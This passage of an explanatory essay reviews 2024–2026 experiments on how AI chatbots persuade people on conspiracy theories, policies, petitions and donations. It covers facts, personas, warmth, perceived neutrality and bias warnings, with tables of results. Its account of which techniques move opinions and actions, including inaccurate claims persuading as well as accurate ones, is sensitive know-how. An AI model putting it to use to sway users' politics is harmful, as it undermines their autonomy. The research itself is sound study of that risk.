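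The chatbots mostly combined politeness with evidence, so their success alone could support either view. But when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, it became far less persuasive. The participants knew they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia, knew it would try to persuade them. They were therefore less likely to mistake the chatbot for a disinterested friend, but the setting was also less like an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

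*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* points out that forbidding a language model to use facts may make it worse in general, which could also explain the result. A chatbot that has to dodge a simple question about a candidate's tax policy may seem evasive or incompetent, and people may reject its case for that reason.

In earlier work, conversations with an AI had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an unusually large amount. To learn why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in *Just the Facts*, a more detailed test of the same idea. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 turned this into a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a conversation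 with the AI. The average rating at the start was about 82.

| Version of the experiment | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation with facts and counterarguments | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the exchange was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
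| Statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated the statement before explaining their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Two of the others tested whether the effect came from how the researchers measured belief, and it apparently did not. The debate version removed the impression of a friendly chat, and the warning removed the impression of a neutral AI, but participants' beliefs still fell by about 9 to 12 points.

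The version of the AI that only informed is the most useful for judging whether a persona matters. Costello and colleagues had another AI rate the persuasion strategies used in each conversation. The informing AI scored 1.42 standard deviations lower than the standard one on building rapport, such as validating the participant and finding common ground, but about the same on facts and rebuttals. Participants who talked to it changed their minds about as much as those who talked to the standard AI.

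The AI without evidence built as much rapport as the standard version and still told participants that their theory was false. But it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders. If a sympathetic speaker had been the main cause of the original effect, more of that effect should have remained without the evidence.

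The experiment can rule out a large effect of rapport but not a modest one. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect, so Costello and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the informing version, the data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference as under the range of differences they considered plausible. But the interval for that difference runs from −3.7 to +4.9 points, so this experiment could easily miss a persona effect of 1.5 points, like Ada's in the invented experiment.

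Persuasion does not seem to depend only on the number of claims. The AI that kept its replies short wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2), but it was not detectably less persuasive. A few claims that answer a person's actual reasons may work as well as a long list. The ban on evidence removed several things at once, including facts, named sources and precision, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

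In a second experiment with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues compared a full conversation with a single AI-written reply to the participant's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single reply and 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated. They estimate that the single reply produced 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). So most of the effect occurred without an exchange in which a relationship could develop.

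People's opinion of the source did make some difference. Across three experiments, the effect of the conversation was 2.13 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. In another experiment, reductions were similar when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

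Facts may work unusually well against conspiracy theories. Whether the Moon landing happened is a factual question, and many believers have never heard a specific rebuttal of their own reasons. The café owner's question also has factual parts, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but she could accept every figure and still disagree with Ada about how to weigh a cleaner's income against a small firm's survival.

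### Slowing the AI down

Another way to test the view is to check whether an AI keeps its advantage over people when it can no longer supply information faster than they can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with a partner who tried to change their opinion. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

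The AI was more persuasive than every group of people it faced. It beat ordinary crowd-workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

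Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The researchers also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The slowed version waited 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). That interval is narrow enough to call the AI and the debaters equivalent by the two-point standard applied earlier to Ada.

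Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on scales from 0 to 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points *more* human, but it persuaded them by 4.2 points less.

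The last two numbers are some evidence against the persona view, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-likeness, because the AI that seemed more human also made two-thirds fewer claims. The result could look the same if seeming human made an AI slightly more persuasive but making so many fewer claims made it much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also changed speed and length together, so some of the fast AI's advantage may have come from giving people less time to think of objections.

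Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant gap between AI and people. The human persuaders' accounts of their own conversations give some support to the same conclusion. In 71% of these conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

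This contest shows that it matters little whether a person or a machine is actually writing, if both supply similar amounts of information. It is weaker evidence on whether it matters who *seems* to be writing, because every participant talked to an unidentified partner in a chat window and none got the same claims from an impersonal page.

The accuracy results also suggest that a persona might still matter. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who can't check a claim have to decide whether to trust it. A persona could make them more willing to believe the same claim, even if the number of claims explains most of the difference between more and less persuasive partners.

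Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation with an AI seems to have only a small lasting effect, even when the AI presents many facts.

### When more facts do not help

The information prompt has not worked everywhere. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* copied it word for word from the British experiments and used it in two American experiments, with 19,145 participants. The issues were the minimum wage and in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. Averaged across models, the prompt did not make the chatbots more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did.

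There were large differences between models behind that average. In the second experiment, which measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, the prompt increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. But GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0, so an instruction to use facts can evidently make a persuasive model less persuasive. An older OpenAI model had also done worse with the prompt in the first experiment.

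The researchers then had an AI rate the strategies in 4,790 of the conversations. Explicit sources, evidence and numbers were practically unrelated to how far people's views moved. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them especially often with the plain prompt. These are correlations, and causation may partly run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced.

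Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more evidence means more persuasion. The value of an extra fact probably depends on what it replaces. With the information prompt, the models used more evidence and fewer appeals to values such as fairness, which may have made some of them less persuasive. But an appeal to fairness is still an argument, and an impersonal page can make it as well as Ada can. So the prompt's failure suggests that facts don't explain all of the persuasion, but it doesn't show that a persona explains the rest.

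### From opinions to actions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions. A campaign for a higher minimum wage may care more about whether the café owner signs its petition than whether she agrees with it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* challenges the view when it comes to such actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

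The researchers found no clear relationship between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

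The same split appears in how much people said they had learned, which in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on opinions and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, as expected from the British work of 2025, but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Prompts for concretely planning when and how to act gained 21.2 points, and prompts that led people through growing commitments gained 20.6. A prompt that allowed the AI to combine all the strategies gained the most, at 23.7 points.

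The lack of a correlation is uncertain. With only 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to +0.5, and with eight conditions the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Even the least effective strategy had a large effect, so information about an issue doesn't stop people from acting.

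Another explanation involves no social response to the AI. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the changes in behaviour came mostly from people who already had. The sceptical café owner needs reasons to support it, but a low-paid cleaner who has always wanted a higher minimum wage may only need to be shown the petition and asked to sign it today. A prompt that is good at persuading sceptics may not be good at getting supporters to sign.

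Even so, given this result, a persona could affect political action more than political opinion. People usually make promises to somebody, and they may find it easier to ignore a line on a web page than to break a promise they have just made to Ada. An assistant with memory could also remind them of the promise the following week. Both effects are plausible, but the petition experiments did not test them. The strategies changed what the AI said and asked for, and no group received the same request from an impersonal tool.

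Facts about what an action achieves may also move people to take it. In the last part of the 2026 contest, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what individual donations accomplish. It raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

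A persona could also increase influence without making any single claim more convincing, if people who like Ada come back to her more often and so read more claims. Experiments with paid participants are poorly suited to measuring this, because participants are paid to start the conversation whether or not they like the assistant.

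## The case that an impersonal, neutral look persuades more

In politics, people tend to wonder whose side a visible speaker is on. When Ada says it would lean towards a higher minimum wage, the café owner may wonder where the opinion came from and whether the company behind Ada cares about small businesses. Four links on a search page are less likely to make her ask, because nobody seems to be giving an opinion. People who hold the third view think this makes the page more influential. A reader who suspects no motive has less reason to look for flaws in an argument, so a system that seems to have no self and no side should meet less resistance than Ada.

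The argument that an impersonal look persuades more assumes that seeming neutral makes a system more persuasive and that a persona makes it seem less neutral. There is good experimental evidence that a system loses influence when people think it is biased against them, but researchers have hardly tested whether a persona makes a system seem biased.

### The machine heuristic

This view draws on a psychological idea called the machine heuristic, which goes back to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008). The original wording is about news and describes the assumption that if a machine chose a story, the choice must be "free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2026).

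The heuristic only works if someone already thinks that machines are fairer or safer than people and something on the screen brings that belief to mind. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) asked 160 people to make airline reservations and found them more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, the type of agent made no difference for people who didn't already believe in the heuristic.

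This suggests how a persona might reduce an assistant's influence. A bare page of results looks mechanical, which may remind the café owner that no person is arguing with her. Ada's sympathy about her costs may make her forget that. But trusting a machine with a card number is different from trusting its politics. Sundar also pointed out that the people who build and run a machine may have motives the machine lacks, and a voter can be suspicious of them too.

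### How neutral AI seems

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people see AI as more neutral than a human opponent. In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants read the same message arguing against their own position on universal healthcare, and the researchers changed only its supposed author. The table shows the average ratings.

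| Supposed author | Bias | Intent to persuade | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (first experiment) | 4.14 | 5.17 | 6.16 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.59 | 5.30 |
| ChatGPT (second experiment) | 4.21 | 5.26 | 6.35 |
| An expert on the topic | 5.06 | 6.54 | 5.82 |

People saw even an expert as more biased than ChatGPT and much more intent on persuading. In two further experiments, people were also more receptive to a message that opposed their views when they thought an AI had written it. The message about vaccination was otherwise attributed to a social media influencer, and the one about gun control to an advocacy group.

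People can be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary. Many people also already distrust influencers and advocacy groups. The larger problem for the third view is that ChatGPT is a chatbot with a name and a first-person voice. These results suggest that people consider such a chatbot more neutral than a human, but they don't show that people would consider a plain page even more neutral.

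It also doesn't follow that AI persuades people *because* it seems neutral. In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) studied 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. All the treated participants talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but the researchers told some that it was ChatGPT, some that it was an expert, and some that it was a fellow participant who disagreed with them. The conversations made people less certain, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. If apparent neutrality were an important reason, the ChatGPT label should have worked better than the fellow-participant label. The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow-participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not.

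Goel and colleagues also checked whether the ChatGPT label worked better on people who considered AI objective and knowledgeable, and found no sign that it did. Goel's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes that there is little evidence that AI's identity as a source drove the persuasion.

Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because people who consider AI objective may also be more trusting in general, or use it more. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found, for example, that participants who thought their opponent in a debate was an AI had 37% higher odds of having moved towards its position than those who thought it was human. The paper stresses that this is only a correlation. Participants may have conceded more readily because they thought they were debating an AI, or they may have decided it was an AI because it had changed their minds.

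More recent evidence contradicts the idea that AI seems neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. A chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control chat about the fire service, belief in the theory fell by 7.9 points on a 100-point scale among those who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 among those who thought it was human.

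Participants rated the chatbot about half a standard deviation less neutral when they knew it was an AI. They also saw it as somewhat more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may have become warier of language models, especially on health, and they doubt that a heuristic about news recommendation systems carries over to chatbots.

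The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained in the group told their partner was human may have been easier to convince. A second AI also rewrote every reply to sound human, which may have seemed odd coming from a partner presented as a machine. Still, the more neutral the partner seemed, the more belief fell. Ballot and colleagues' results fit the claim that seeming neutral helps persuade people, but they also suggest that machines don't always seem neutral.

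### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

To find out whether perceived neutrality causes persuasion, researchers have to change it at random. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists:

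- the government should cut spending in hard times as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
- each job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen
- trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

ChatGPT then argued against one of the participant's beliefs over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive without inventing evidence.

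Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The control group saw a waiting screen. The second read a general note that developers try to make AI balanced but that no system is perfectly neutral. The third read a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read a "heavy" warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans learned, for example, that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's re-election, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

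| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | – |
| General note about bias | 1.17 | 2% |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the heavy warning's effect is a loss of 16% to 40%. The heavy warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group ended up rejecting it, compared with 22.1% of those who read the warning.

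This is the best evidence for the third view, because the warnings changed what people thought of ChatGPT while its instructions stayed the same. But most of the persuasion evidently didn't depend on ChatGPT seeming neutral, since people who had just read that it was biased against their party, and that its maker had helped their opponents, still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who had read nothing.

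The general note made no detectable difference, with an estimated effect of 0.017 standard deviations (90% confidence interval about −0.08 to +0.11). The whole interval is within 0.15 of zero, and DiGiuseppe and Robison had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest, so by their standard the note had practically no effect. People seem to mind a system that favours their opponents much more than one that is merely imperfect. The note also included some reassurance, mentioning diverse training data and efforts to reduce bias. If reassurance makes a chatbot more persuasive, the gain was too small to show here, or the admission of bias cancelled it.

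The heavy warning, which put a human face on the company, reduced persuasion by only 0.07 points more than the light one, well within the margin of error. The warnings' effects didn't clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, although Republicans in the control group were already more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison considered three ways a warning might work. People might stop making an effort and discount whatever the chatbot said. They might dismiss its evidence, or they might argue against it. To tell these apart, the researchers counted the words each participant wrote and had another AI compare 2,010 participants' transcripts in pairs. The AI judged which person in each pair was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 60 comparisons per run.

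A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, converted these decisions into a score $\theta$ for each participant. Leaving ties aside, the scores have this meaning:

$$P(i \text{ is more argumentative than } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If two people have equal scores, the AI is equally likely to pick either. If one person's score is a point higher, it picks that person about 73% of the time.

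Participants who read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. They showed little sign of giving up or becoming dismissive, though the dismissiveness scores were less reliable. A café owner who had been warned might ask where ChatGPT's figures come from and bring up her own experience of hiring, instead of saying that it had a point.

This fits the idea that a neutral look helps a system persuade by giving people no reason to resist. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people argued, so the arguing may have been a result of the chatbot's failure to persuade rather than its cause. People who aren't convinced will naturally keep objecting.

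The warnings may also reduce influence in the longer run. People who read the heavy warning were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, and they trusted AI chatbots slightly less. The experiment covered a single short conversation, so it can't show whether they would actually use ChatGPT less or whether the lower trust would last.

### Chatbots that belong to a party

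If showing a political side provokes resistance, a chatbot that openly supports a party should provoke a lot of it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 gave chatbots a partisan identity, although changing people's opinions on issues was not the main goal of either.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. A chatbot then presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Its party and stance varied independently, so a Democrat who opposed tariffs might meet a Republican chatbot that also opposed them. The chatbot stayed civil in every condition.

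Before the conversations, participants felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, and a disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1. The agreeing opponents made people warmer towards the other party, while the disagreeing allies made them cooler towards their own. After at least a month, nearly all these differences had disappeared.

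No condition made participants' own positions on the issue measurably more moderate or more extreme than the others did. The most important question for the third view is whether disagreement moved people less when it came from the opposing party. Judging from Kim and colleagues' figures, the effect of disagreement differed by only about 0.4 points between the two parties, with a confidence interval from about −1.8 to +2.6. A partisan label therefore didn't reduce persuasion by much, but there was hardly any persuasion to reduce. About a quarter of participants also failed the check on how they had understood the chatbot, which may have weakened the effects.

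*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that always represented a typical member of the opposing party, with no scripted positions. Its five studies, with 3,960 participants, mainly measured feelings and behaviour towards the other party rather than participants' own policy views. In one study, Democrats talked with a Republican chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes. They then rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among people who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. In a later study, most of this gain faded within a week.

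Another of these studies measured how much people would put up with to avoid such a conversation. Participants chose repeatedly between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a varying length of time. They had to carry out their final choice. On average, three minutes with a human opponent seemed as bad as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent.

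The AI opponent obviously took a side, so its advantage can't have come from seeming neutral. A more likely reason is that no real person could judge the participant or take offence. That may make people more willing to listen to any AI system, whether it is Ada or a search page, but the effect could weaken if a persona made people care what the AI thought of them.

### Machines in political campaigns

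People may also object to a machine taking part in politics at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign on the other side of it wanted to contact them. The campaign was described as wanting either to inform or to persuade them, through either a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows how these differences changed average ratings on seven-point scales, with the American figure first.

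| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

The first column of figures supports the third view. Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom to think or act as they like. An open attempt to persuade apparently provokes it before anyone has made an argument. A system that seems only to inform would provoke less of it.

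The figures for AI fit this view less well. Using a chatbot made the contact less acceptable, when it should have made it more acceptable if people thought of machines as impartial. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that people see political persuasion as a job for humans, who can believe in a cause and answer for what they say. However, every description made clear that the campaign disagreed with the participant, so no one had reason to think that its chatbot was neutral. People may assume that a machine is impartial only when they don't know that one side is using it.

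Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had also expected people to find a chatbot especially objectionable when it tried to persuade. In the United States, they found no significant sign that the two penalties reinforced each other. In Britain, the combination was less bad on several measures than the separate penalties would suggest.

Participants in the experiment judged an imagined contact, and none of them heard an argument. People can disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still be persuaded by what it tells them. Although participants found a chatbot less acceptable than a human, they were no less willing to talk to it.

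### Whether a persona costs neutrality

None of these experiments compared the same AI with and without a persona. In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison gave their chatbot the same instructions in all four groups, telling it to try to seem human and not to volunteer that it was an AI, though participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Most people in the control group still had no strong opinion about its political bias. A human-like manner doesn't seem to make people assume that a chatbot is partisan, but without a plainer version for comparison, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

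The effect probably depends on which part of the persona people notice. Ada's greeting reveals nothing about its politics, but it takes a side when it says it would lean towards a rise. The café owner could also find a page with no speaker one-sided, if its heading were "Why the minimum wage must go up". The third view is therefore more plausible for apparent opinions than for a name or a friendly tone. Ada's warmth could even make it seem less biased, if it convinced the owner that Ada had nothing against small businesses.

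It is also unclear whether a neutral assistant persuades best. The warnings made ChatGPT seem hostile to the participant's party, and no group was told that it was on their side. An assistant that seemed to share the café owner's politics might persuade her better than a neutral one, particularly on a point where she didn't expect an ally to disagree. To seem that way, it would need a persona or an openly partisan publisher.

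## Experiments that change the speaker and keep the arguments

An experiment can give two groups of people the same arguments but make the speaker seem more human to one group. That group should change its views more than the other if a persona adds influence, about as much if persuasion comes almost entirely from facts and arguments, and less if a speaker who seems neutral is more persuasive.

Several experiments from 2024 to 2026 come close to changing the speaker while keeping the arguments the same, although in live conversations the researchers could control only the AI's instructions or arguments, not its exact words. People usually noticed the human-like cue, and in some experiments they judged the AI differently because of it. The effects on opinions and choices were mostly small, undetectable or negative. In the main exception, talking avatars changed which products people chose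 but had no detectable effect on their support for policies. The experiments on real political questions mostly changed the supposed author or the voice, and none isolated the effect of a friendlier manner.

### A tool, an expert or nobody in particular

The closest test so far is *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, such as an unconventional theory about disease. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o then argued against it with facts and evidence over two rounds. The researchers independently varied whether they introduced the AI as an AI tool or an expert, and whether it wrote in a neutral tone or a more conversational, human-like one.

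In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), confidence fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and about 6 points for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference. The results also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their belief.

This fits the second view, but a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed a modest persona effect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a similar experiment, changes on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that spread, comparing the half of Boissin's participants who got the human-like tone with the half who didn't would give a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is a quarter of the average effect on conspiracy theories.

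The closest match to comparing Ada with an impersonal tool is comparing the human-sounding expert with the plain-sounding AI tool. Each of those groups had only about 240 people, so the margin of error is about 4.3 points. The experiment could easily miss an effect of 1.5 points, like the one in the invented minimum-wage experiment. Even the plain-sounding tool was a chatbot that argued with people, so the experiment had no truly impersonal version.

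Many people also didn't think the "expert" was human. In answers to a follow-up question, 45% of that group described a human, and 21% mentioned that they might have talked to an AI. If the label affects only people who believe it, an effect of 4 points among believers would produce a gap of less than 2 points between the groups.

Boissin told Dolan that the source may still matter in other settings and that the team plans to study political attitudes. A belief in a secret government plot is loosely political, but evidence can refute it more easily than it can refute an opinion on the minimum wage.

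In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used real policy questions and changed the stated author while keeping the text identical. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy on geoengineering, drug importation, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author.

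The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to +0.80) and 0.11 points more than people who saw no author (−1.73 to +1.96). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The group without a label is especially useful because a text with no apparent author is close to an impersonal tool. Hovland and Weiss had no such group when they compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. In this experiment, naming a human expert as the author added about 1.15 points to the text's effect compared with no label, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to +3.0. Some readers seem to have assumed there was an author anyway, since 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an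 AI had.

The AI label and no label are equivalent by the two-point standard applied earlier to Ada, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to +1.7. The AI and human labels can't be called equivalent by that standard, because their interval extends to −2.6. The human label could still have an advantage of more than two points.

Two results hint that this advantage is real. Among people who believed their label, it was 1.82 points (−0.10 to +3.74). But 74 people doubted the human label and only 29 doubted the AI label, so excluding the doubters makes the groups less comparable. Older people also moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked, which makes a chance finding more likely.

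Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, to give the labels a good chance of making a difference. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers suspect an AI label would reduce persuasion more if a message sounded personal. If so, Ada's sympathy for the café owner could be less persuasive than the same words from a human adviser. The experiment didn't test this, because the labels only named an author and added no warmth, memory or first-person voice.

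### Greetings, praise and emojis

Yazan and colleagues changed an assistant's manner instead of its label. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city with worsening floods, and a plan to protect it with automatic barriers. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, starting from a list the researchers supplied, before giving their decision and rating again.

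The assistant had to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same pre-written counterarguments in every condition and followed a template: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing line that encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The tailored version referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. About 100 people talked to each of the four combinations.

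| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (95% interval) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 (6.7 to 16.3) | 60.3% |
| Tailored only | 4.4 (−0.2 to 9.0) | 54.2% |
| Warm only | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) | 57.5% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 (3.5 to 12.9) | 56.4% |

The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone reduced the effect by 7.7 points (1.1 to 14.3), and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6 (1.0 to 14.2). The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the one with neither, but the interval runs from 10.2 points less to 3.0 more.

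This is the opposite of what the first view predicts, but the estimates are unreliable. The researchers' figures imply that a study of this size can reliably detect a single cue's effect only if the effect is about 9.5 points or more. Studies too small to detect an effect reliably tend to exaggerate it when they do find it. Warmth also seemed to lower persuasion by 7.7 points without tailoring and raise it by 4.0 points with tailoring, though the increase was not significant. Averaged over both cases, warmth lowered persuasion by 1.9 points, with an interval from a 6.5-point decrease to a 2.8-point increase.

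An assistant like Ada is friendly and also remembers the café, so the most relevant comparison is between assistants with both cues and assistants with neither. There is no sign in that comparison that the cues make an assistant more persuasive, though a gain of up to 3 points is still possible.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The analogies made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Praise and personal references may also have looked like attempts to persuade, as the third view suggests. On that view, the neutral assistant should have seemed more impartial. It did score highest on a seven-point trust scale that included whether it gave unbiased information, with 5.09 against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others. However, differences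 that small could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated the warm assistants 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.49, yet they trusted both about equally. The neutral score was above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. The warm assistants expressed warmth through greetings, praise and emojis. An assistant that listens and responds with sympathy might have a different effect.

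The cues also had no detectable effect on what people decided. In every condition, more than half of the people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. A public budget is a political subject, but participants had no prior opinions about Harborview, and no party had taken a side.

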